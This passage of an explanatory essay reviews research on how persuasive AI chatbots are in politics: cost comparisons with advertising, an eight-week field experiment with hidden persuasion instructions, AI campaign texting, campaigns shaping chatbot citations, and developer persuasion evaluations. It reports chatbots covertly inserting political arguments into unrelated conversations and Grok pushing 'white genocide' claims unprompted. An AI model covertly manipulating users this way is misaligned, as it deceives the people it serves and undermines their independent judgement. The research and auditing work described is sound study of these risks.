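The advertising price may also be too high. In Google's data, these advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings. At those prices, advertising would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1 per cent of its effect survived.

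Better models make chatbots more persuasive, but not enough to change the cost ranking. When Chen and colleagues tested newer models in August 2025, conversations were 1.5 times as persuasive as a video on immigration and 2.3 times as persuasive as their estimate for a video on the minimum wage. If the lasting effects grew in the same proportion, the lowest cost estimate for chatbots would fall from $48 to between $21 and $32.

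The assumptions make more sense if the test was meant to be generous to chatbots. The researchers wanted to know whether LLMs posed a greater threat than ordinary campaigning, and called the calculation a "bounding exercise". Even with nearly every advantage, the chatbot was only about twice as cost-effective as advertising. The figures are misleading as a forecast of what a campaign would pay.

The journal version did not change the comparison much. According to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), it gives $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for other methods, and has 5,150 participants in the first experiment. The unchanged $100 suggests that the 1 per cent assumption also stayed, but the numbers have since circulated without it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) quotes the new range as evidence that persuasion is now "dirt cheap"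 in theory, though it otherwise argues that getting people's attention is the hard part.

Chen and colleagues also concluded that advertising was easier to expand. They estimated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, while talking to all 110,000 of Prolific's active American users would win 5,500. Their projection for Meta fits this conclusion less well. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, 0.9 per cent had a conversation of at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, more than the YouTube campaign.

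That projection is probably too high, because people may trust an invitation from a university more than one from a campaign. The YouTube figure also depends on the 1 per cent assumption, and would be 294,000 votes at 14 per cent. All these "votes" are changes of opinion about a policy.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company whose chatbot people already use would not have to recruit them. It could instruct the chatbot to slip political arguments into everyday conversations for months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) used a field experiment to test how well this would work.

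They built a chatbot with web search, voice and most other features of a commercial product, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. Then they emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, even though the study paid participants. They used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began, and could import a summary of their preferences from another chatbot. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

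- 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The hidden instructions told the chatbot to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only if the subject fit. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday subjects.

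The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to come across the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore made two changes for all three groups, adding an economic news story to the chatbot's daily digest and putting suggested questions about the economy on its home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had been in at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, though the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

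Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations (uncertainty range almost exactly zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments changed support by an estimated 1 percentage point (range −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation by 21 (17 to 25).

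The weekly surveys found no detectable effect at any point and no sign that one was building up. This is some evidence that small nudges from a familiar assistant don't accumulate, but it covers only eight weeks and few nudges per person. People had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot argued for it, and 1.8 if it argued against it.

### Why so little changed

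Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is a stricter count than the 60 per cent who came across any mention. If the instructions affected no one else, dividing the average effect across the group, 0.034, by 0.51 gives the effect on these people. Velez and colleagues report it as 0.068 standard deviations, with a range of 0 to 0.136.

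So if the chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would have roughly doubled but still been less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. The people it did reach received very little persuasion. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, and they appeared in the middle of an answer about something else.

Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately afterward. Among participants who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the argument had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations on those who heard it. Widening the window to seven days reduced the estimate to 0.087. The effect probably faded somewhat, but people who happened to talk about the economy just before the survey may also have differed from the rest.

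Hearing the argument more often did not seem to change people's opinions more. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet their opinions changed by similar amounts.

The models could persuade people about basic income. In a separate test on Prolific, an overt conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues had also tried similar hidden instructions about social media, paying participants to discuss that subject with the chatbot. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, with 0.10 remaining three weeks later. Similar hidden instructions thus had a larger effect when people were already talking about the subject.

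### What users noticed, and what the experiment leaves open

Some users noticed the covert persuasion. People who used the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than those who used the ordinary one to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.13 points on a five-point scale. People noticed the persuasion far more in the overt conversation. Their ratings of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them were 1.55 standard deviations higher than those of the comparison group, which chatted about autumn.

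Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this would risk losing customers, and would risk losing more if it pushed harder. The evidence that customers would leave is fairly thin. People in the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, so people who wanted to leave had a reason to stay.

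The researchers give several reasons the experiment could overstate the danger. They chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, paid participants for regular use, and added features to create openings for persuasion. They expect the effect would be smaller on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study could make the danger look smaller than it is. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade. Participants knew they were in a study that might show them persuasive material, and four weeks is a short time to come to rely on an assistant. The sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters as a whole. The effect was so small that the team cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so how long the effect lasted is unknown.

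Even a tiny effect could matter if the audience were large enough. If a third of voters used the chatbot and covert persuasion changed 1 per cent of their votes in the same direction, the result would shift by a third of a percentage point, at almost no cost to the company. But the 1 per cent is an experimental estimate whose range includes zero, and the experiment measured support for a hypothetical proposal rather than votes.

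### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns do not own a popular chatbot, so in 2026 some tried to start conversations by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of campaigns using LLMs loaded with approved material. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who was "personally pretty against AI". The campaigns use the chatbots to record what voters care about, and some also use them to try to change voters' minds.

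*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) gives figures from the firms that sell these services. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than a hundred in 2026. By July it had signed up about half that number. Vector Political said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said 5 to 10 per cent of people replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchanged ten or more texts. On those figures, 0.5 to 2 per cent of the people it contacted had anything like the long conversations in the experiments.

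The group Defend Our Courts used Convos before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026 to support Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reported that the group had, by its own count, texted more than 1.1 million voters and received over 10,000 replies, a response rate of about 0.9 per cent.

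A generous estimate is that the chatbot won about 500 votes, which assumes that every reply led to a full conversation and that each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect Chen and colleagues assumed. Spread over everyone who received a text, that is 0.045 percentage points, about the same as the 0.05 points they gave a YouTube advertisement under their most pessimistic assumption. This estimate excludes any effect on people who read the text but did not reply. Taylor won easily, but no one measured whether the chatbot contributed.

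A conversation by text has some advantages over an advertisement. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, said in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* that anyone who had received a text could reply with a question at any time during the campaign. The campaign also learns what people ask about, and could use this to improve its other messages. In the 2010s, a campaign would have needed a large team of volunteers to reply to everyone.

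Getting the first reply may become harder as more campaigns do this. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with technology, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI was not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". In North Dakota and California, campaigns must say in their first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a human or an AI contacting them for a campaign, and reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. These imagined reactions are only a rough guide to how people respond to a real text.

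The figures on AI texting count messages and replies. They come either from firms that sell the service, which have the same reason to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica had, or, in Wisconsin, from a group using it to help a candidate. Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told Javaid that clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later, as happened with Cambridge Analytica's work after 2016. A campaign could find out much sooner whether its texts worked, at least for its own purposes, by withholding them from a random group of voters.

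### Voters who start the conversation

People who ask a chatbot about an election seek out its answers, so nobody has to find a way to reach them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter who used Claude to research the Los Angeles primary and asked how to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival on the city council. According to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), canvassers have noticed that voters who once asked them about something on social media now mention what ChatGPT told them.

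Such conversations make up a very small part of chatbot use. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations that Americans had with it between 21 and 27 September 2026. Its results, as Velez and colleagues cite them, were:

| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues in general | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Requests for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |

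On the chatbot that Velez's team built, about 0.7 per cent of conversations during the experiment concerned the midterms, which is similar.

These are shares of conversations, and the share of people could be much larger. If a typical user had ten conversations a week and nobody asked about the election more than once, 0.51 per cent of conversations would mean that about one user in twenty asked about it that week. The share over a whole campaign could be a good deal higher. Only about one user in a thousand would ask for a recommendation each week. The sample ended more than five weeks before election day, and Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that people look for more political information as elections approach, though they mostly want information rather than recommendations.

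None of this shows whether the answers changed anyone's vote. Someone who asks which candidate supports rent control may just be looking for the candidate they would have chosen anyway. Velez and colleagues also point out that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

### Influencing the answers from outside

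Campaigns can influence what chatbots tell these voters without controlling the chatbots. An LLM's training data ends at a certain date, so it needs to search the web for recent news about candidates. Anthropic tested Claude on more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms to see whether it would run a search. When Claude does search, its answer can include information from the pages it finds, including pages that a campaign wrote.

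NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reported on researchers who compared chatbots' answers about Georgia's two Senate candidates. The chatbots repeatedly cited the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Republicans had the advantage on questions about the economy. WTOP reported that campaigns were using a tool to study such answers, and that chatbots were more likely to cite local than national news. The answers also changed with the language of the question.

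A campaign that improves its website so that chatbots will find it may simply be giving voters better information. A foreign government could also publish misleading pages for chatbots to find, without buying advertisements or revealing its identity. Those pages would reach people only if they asked the right questions and the chatbot selected the pages over many others.

A chatbot's citation of a page is even weaker evidence of persuasion than a count of conversations. A researcher would have to show that the page changed the answer, that voters read the answer, and that it changed their opinions. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have a larger effect than the hidden instructions they tested. That is plausible, because the user would have asked about the subject and would get a full answer instead of a passing remark.

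### Control by the owner

The company that runs a chatbot can change its answers directly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, sinus treatments and other unrelated subjects. This was too obvious to have worked as persuasion, but it showed that a widely used chatbot could start pushing a political claim unprompted.

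A company that wanted to avoid attention would have to be more selective. It could raise a subject only where it fitted, as in the eight-week experiment, but would probably achieve little. Or it could wait for users to ask about an election and slant the answer, which the experiment did not test. Slanted answers would reach fewer people, but those people would be interested, and many would have no particular reason to suspect the chatbot. Chen and colleagues worry about a similar danger, in which someone else gains control of a chatbot that people rely on for political advice.

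Anything a chatbot does to persuade people has to appear in what it writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes. Auditors would need to imitate many kinds of user. The chatbot in the experiment argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so an auditor using a single account would have seen it argue only one side.

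## From changed attitudes to votes

A voter who likes a candidate better after reading a message or arguing with a chatbot may not hold that opinion until election day, or may not act on it. Political scientists had spent years testing whether persuasion lasts and changes votes before Cambridge Analytica closed. Their results are the main reason to doubt that the company changed many votes in 2016.

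### Campaign contact in real elections

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine new ones. Most were field experiments on mail, advertisements, phone calls or canvassing. The table gives average effects from the earlier studies, in percentage points of support for the campaign's side.

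| Type of contact | Average effect | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 points | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 points | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 points | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary elections | 4.5 points | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 points | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The best estimate is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure consistent with the data is about one in 175. The best estimate is an average that depends heavily on one mail experiment, which carries about 70 per cent of the statistical weight. Studies of personal contact, which ought to be the most persuasive kind, were few and imprecise.

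Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. It enrolled voters in surveys on a wide range of subjects, and its canvassers then gave each of them either a persuasive message or a placebo. The average effect was almost exactly zero in the randomised tests that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign. The margin was about 2 points either way, so an effect of 1 point is still possible. Poor canvassing can't explain the result, because these canvassers had achieved an effect of 11 points in Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary the year before.

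Early contact with voters sometimes raised support for a candidate, but the effect didn't last. In late August 2016, canvassing by Working America raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. By election day, researchers found no remaining effect on those voters. They also detected no immediate effect from the same canvassing in the final weeks of the campaign.

### Party labels and familiar candidates

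Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most American voters already agree with their own party on the issues they care about, so learning more about the candidates usually gives them another reason to vote as they would have anyway. By the last weeks of a campaign, they have also heard the main arguments from both sides in the news. In a primary, all the candidates have the same party label, and a ballot measure usually has none, so a new argument can make more difference. The LLM experiments fit this explanation, since conversations moved opinion on a psychedelics ballot measure several times as far as opinion on Harris and Trump.

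The common objection that campaigns persuade people but cancel each other out could explain why an election result barely moves, but not the results of these experiments. An opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group can't reply only to them, so any effect of the contact should still show up as a difference between the groups.

There may be exceptions. In a separate summary, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America used early field experiments to find groups of persuadable voters, and that in one state this produced 5.6 additional votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. Cambridge Analytica promised something similar, but Working America found its voters by measuring who responded to canvassing. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the comparisons weren't randomized, and the researchers warn that the result could be a fluke.

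### Advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested advertisements from the election that made Cambridge Analytica famous. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed new samples of Americans either one or two current presidential advertisements or, for comparison, one for car insurance. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 people in total.

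The advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Both effects were measured in people who had just watched the advertisement, so one showing in ordinary life probably has a smaller effect.

Coppock and colleagues also looked for advertisements or audiences with much larger effects. They found little difference between attack and promotional advertisements, between battleground states and others, or between Democrats, Republicans and independents. These results weaken the case for targeted advertising, but the researchers did not measure personality, so they did not directly test psychographic profiles.

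Unlike Kalla and Broockman, they found no sign that persuasion was weaker in the general election than in the primaries. But even during the primaries, they asked about voting in the general election. They did not test how easily advertisements could move a voter from one candidate to another within the same party, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

Critics of such experiments say that one advertisement is too small a dose. A pollster compared it to testing someone's health after a single potato chip. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an entire programme. In 2020 the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Donald Trump in five battleground states. It targeted voters it considered persuadable, most of whom paid little attention to politics.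 About 1.7 million people in the treatment group were shown advertisements an average of 754 times each, and another 288,000 people were in the control group.

The programme's estimated effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a range of −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant. Public records show whether people voted but not for whom, so Aggarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the advertisements won votes by changing anyone's choice of candidate.

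None of these studies measured Cambridge Analytica's own work. But the company sold its services in a contest between two well-known candidates from opposing parties, where other campaigns had barely detectable effects. We would need strong evidence that its methods were unusual to believe that it did much better, and the ICO found that they were ordinary.

### How long the effects of LLMs last

Most LLM experiments measure opinion immediately after the conversation, when the effect is probably largest. In the Science experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The immediate effect was about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, so 3 to 4 points lasted the month.

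Chen and colleagues got a similar result for college tuition, where about 5 of the original 13 points remained after five weeks. More of the chatbot's effect lasted on an average of three related questions, where 57 per cent remained (0.21 of the original 0.36 points on a five-point scale). So the share that lasts can depend a good deal on how researchers measure opinion.

In that study, the effect of the video of a teacher lasted just as well as the chatbot's, with 56 per cent remaining. There is no sign here that people keep an opinion longer because they formed it while talking to an AI. About a third of the participants did not return for the second survey.

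An effect that lasts a month could matter in an election, and 3 or 4 points would be large compared with the effects in the field experiments. But after these studies, participants probably heard few people arguing about the same policy. Canvassing in Ohio lost its effect during a campaign in which voters kept hearing about the candidates. An experiment during an election is the best guide to how well the effects of LLM persuasion would last under those conditions.

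Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had people talk with a model that supported either Harris or Trump. They asked participants to rate the candidates and to say how they would vote if the election were that day. After conversations with the model that supported Harris, the share intending to vote for her was 2.1 points higher than before. After conversations with the model that supported Trump, the share intending to vote for him was 1.4 points higher. In Canada, when the model was free to use facts, conversations raised intended votes by 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 points for Pierre Poilievre.

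The American effects were less clear when the researchers surveyed participants again. People who had talked with the pro-Harris model were still 3.0 points more likely to intend to vote for her than people who had talked with the pro-Trump model, with a range of 0.4 to 5.5. The two groups no longer differed in intended votes for Trump. The samples were too small to show whether persuasion lasted better for one candidate than for the other.

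These results are closer to votes than ratings are, but they are still survey answers. People may tell researchers they have changed their minds and then vote for their usual party.

### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would act after talking with a chatbot. It reports two experiments in Britain, with 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. The researchers assigned each participant a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. A leading model then tried to persuade them to sign it, without revealing this purpose. A control group talked with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

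The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Afterwards, anyone willing to sign had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from their bonus. When they could raise money for it by clicking up to 100 times, they made 2.3 more clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

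Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the methods that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between a method's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

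Those correlations are weaker evidence than they sound because they rest on so few data points. With 15 combinations, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies, 0.18 is compatible with −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare methods of persuasion rather than individuals, so they do not show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

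In the second experiment, instructing the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a model that could choose freely among all the strategies. The more participants said they had learned from a method, the more it tended to change their attitudes (the correlations were 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but learning did not predict signing in either experiment.

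The likely reason is that persuading and mobilising are different tasks. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among those who did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons has little to learn from another argument, but may never have got round to signing anything. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American election. Talking to a model that backed their own candidate raised Harris's and Trump's supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points. Talking to one that backed the other candidate had no clear effect on turnout.

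Forecasts based only on studies of attitudes may therefore miss an LLM's ability to get existing supporters to act. They may also be wrong about which model or technique would win a campaign the most votes. But we can't work out from either finding how many signatures equal a vote. Signing took about a minute and came straight after the conversation, with nobody arguing the other side, and the researchers paid participants for their time. Voting may take much more effort and happen weeks later. The petition study is better evidence about turnout than about voters changing sides.

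### From a 10-point shift to votes

We can combine these steps in an example. Suppose an electorate has one million voters, and a conversation with a chatbot moves opinion on an important issue by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The campaign wants to know how many people will switch to its candidate. The example assumes that:

- 1 per cent of voters have the conversation, which is roughly what campaigns could expect from text messages in 2026.
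- 40 per cent of the shift remains on election day, as in the Science experiments.
- Each remaining point adds 0.2 percentage points to the candidate's support among those voters.
- The opposing campaign wins back half of the people who would have switched.

The conversation reaches 10,000 people. Their opinion is still 4 points higher on election day (10 × 0.4), which raises support for the candidate by 0.8 percentage points (4 × 0.2), or 80 people. The opposing campaign's efforts halve that to 40. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 80 votes in a million.

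The conversion rate of 0.2 is a guess. The rate seems to be higher for ratings of candidates. The advertisements Coppock and colleagues tested moved ratings by 1.2 points out of 100 and voting intentions by 0.7, and the American results in Lin and colleagues' study have a similar ratio. But a voter can change their mind about the minimum wage and still dislike the candidate who wants to raise it. None of these studies measured how many votes follow from a change of opinion on a single issue.

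The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | People who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who have the conversation | 0.5% | 30% | 20 to 1,200 |
| Share of the shift that remains | 0% | 60% | 0 to 60 |
| Support gained per remaining point | 0.05 points | 0.7 points | 10 to 140 |
| Share of switches that survive opposition | 0% | 100% | 0 to 80 |

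The number of people a chatbot could win over depends far more on exposure than on any other assumption. With every other assumption at its high value, a chatbot that reaches 1 per cent of voters wins over 420 people, while one that reaches 30 per cent wins over 12,600, enough to change the margin by 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the 10-point chatbot with a 15.9-point one, the most persuasive that Hackenburg and colleagues thought possible in the Science experiments, would raise the original answer only from 40 people to 64.

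The other assumptions matter most at the low end. If the effect disappears before election day, as Working America's did in Ohio, the number of people the chatbot reached makes no difference. An opponent with an equally good chatbot and equally large audience could also cancel the gain.

The largest figures are the least realistic, because they combine the reach of a popular chatbot with the effect of a conversation that participants were paid to have. In the eight-week experiment with covert persuasion, the average shift was equivalent to about 1.25 points on a 0 to 100 scale. If 30 per cent of voters in the example use the chatbot, a shift of that size produces about 150 switches instead of 1,200.

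### Small effects in close elections

Very small effects can still decide an election. About 14 million people voted in the three states that gave Trump victory in 2016, so the 40,000 switches that would have changed the result were about 0.3 per cent of the votes. Kalla and Broockman's estimates don't rule out an effect of that size for a campaign that reached nearly everyone. Coppock and colleagues similarly argue that candidates may be right to spend money on advertising because a small effect could decide whether they win.

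But the same is true of canvassing, mail, a candidate's visit to a town or a bad week of news, so a close result doesn't make any one of them decisive.

Nobody knows before an election how close it will be, so a small effect has only a small chance of changing the winner. Suppose the margin in a competitive race is equally likely to fall anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 10-point win. A method that improves the margin by 0.1 points changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than that, which has a probability of 0.1 ÷ 20, or one in 200. A party that used the method in 400 such races could expect to win two more, which may well justify the cost.

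## How claims about persuasion are made and tested

A political consultancy that has no effect on voters will still win about half of its evenly matched races. If 100 such firms each work on four of these races, about six (100 ÷ 2⁴) will win all four by luck and can truthfully advertise a perfect record. Cambridge Analytica worked for both Ted Cruz and Donald Trump in the 2016 election. Cruz lost, and the firm's executives talked about Trump's victory when they met someone they believed was a client.

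### Sellers, clients and critics

The people who know most about a firm's work often have little reason to correct its claims. The firm wants more clients, and the campaign staff who hired it want to believe they spent the money well. The losing side may also find it easier to blame manipulation than an unpopular candidate.

Critics can also spread a seller's claims by accepting what it says its technology can do and turning that into a warning. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls this "criti-hype". Journalists at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, admitted in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* that they were often fond of criti-hype themselves.

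Motherboard had earlier republished a widely read Swiss article about Cambridge Analytica. Mathieson writes in *The paranoid style in IT journalism* that the article described the psychologist Michal Kosinski as racked with guilt at having developed ideas that the company exploited. Such a portrayal alarms readers, but it also implies that the ideas work. Mathieson compares this kind of journalism to horror fiction, which holds people's attention whether or not it addresses the central issue.

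### Substitutes for measuring persuasion

Measuring persuasion properly takes a control group and a lot of people, so firms often report something easier. One such measure is a model's accuracy on its training data. Accuracy is likely to be much lower for new people, as the ICO noted of Cambridge Analytica's models. In the extreme case, a model that had memorised the answers of 1,000 quiz takers would score 100 per cent on them but do no better than guessing on the next voter. Even perfect accuracy in predicting personality would not show that anyone had been persuaded.

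Clicks are another common measure, but people click on advertisements for many reasons, including annoyance. In Matz and colleagues' beauty campaign, the matched advertisements led to more purchases but not more clicks.

People's ratings of how persuasive messages seem do not reliably predict which message will be more effective. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasive communication, reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measure of actual effect. The message rated more persuasive was the more effective one in only 58 per cent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance.

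Defenders of ratings point out that people who rate a message highly tend to change their minds more than people who rate it lower. This can be true even when ratings don't help a campaign choose between messages, as an example with four readers shows.

| Reader | Message | Rating out of 7 | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 4 points |
| 2 | A | 4 | 2 points |
| 3 | B | 5 | 5 points |
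| 4 | B | 3 | 3 points |

Across the four readers, higher ratings go with larger changes in opinion (correlation 0.6). But message A has the higher average rating (5 versus 4), while message B changes opinion more on average (4 points versus 3), so a campaign that chose by rating would send the less effective message.

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a similar result for real messages early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a standard public health message. But when the researchers tested four of them, none consistently increased people's intention to follow the guidelines more than the standard message did.

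Campaigns also trust the judgement of professionals. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages on more than 67,000 people, then asked about 1,500 people who worked in politics to predict the results. The practitioners did barely better than chance. Members of the public expected larger effects than the practitioners did, but after adjusting for that difference, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better.

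In some studies, experts predict the effects of messages more accurately than laypeople do. *Politicizing mask-wearing* found this when academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. But every group overestimated the effects, so even an expert with a good sense of which message is best may overstate its effect.

### Trials with a published plan

Cambridge Analytica's executives asked people to trust their claims about the company's results. Much of the evidence on how well chatbots persuade comes instead from randomised trials. Researchers preregister many of these trials by recording, before they see the results, how they will run the trial and analyse the data.

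Preregistration makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Suppose a firm checks 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless advertisement, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by accident. The chance that at least one does is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the firm publishes only that outcome, outsiders cannot tell that it checked 19 others.

Chen and colleagues preregistered both of their trials comparing chatbots with videos and chose in advance which personal characteristics to adjust for. In the first trial, they also checked whether the people who skipped the five-week follow-up differed between groups. They reported that the chatbot had no advantage, a finding that a firm selling chatbots would have had good reason to leave out.

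The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took part in the experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in Science. Random assignment and a control group make the result depend less on what the researchers hoped to see, which matters because an institute set up to look for risks may have reasons to find them.

Preregistration doesn't protect every number in a paper. Chen and colleagues' cost comparison, for example, still depended on an untested assumption about advertising.

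### Developers' own evaluations

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares the model's effect on people's opinions with that of human persuaders. The test involved more than 3,800 people in states where forecasters did not expect a close Senate race. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human ones, and its spoken conversations had 65 per cent. In a separate test of written material, the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professionals, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

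Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's assessment of o1, another model from 2024. OpenAI classified the model's political persuasion as a "medium risk", mainly because of how persuasive people thought its messages were. If O'Keefe's results apply to o1, it could have been much more or much less persuasive than the ratings suggested.

Anthropic asked people for their opinions before and after they read an argument. But Chen and colleagues found the study's design unclear, and noted that people who read human-written arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. This could have distorted the comparison with AI-written arguments in either direction.

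### Tests on simulated people

Testing persuasion on people is expensive, and some tests would be unethical because they involve deceiving participants. Many researchers therefore have one LLM try to persuade another. In MakeMePay, a test OpenAI has used, the model being tested plays a con artist and tries to talk a second model into donating money.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine automated tests on the same 15 models, and seven models came first in at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.25. Among the five most advanced models it was 0.00, so the choice of test can determine which of them looks most persuasive.

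Part of the disagreement came from models that refused to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of one manipulation test and nearly every round of another.

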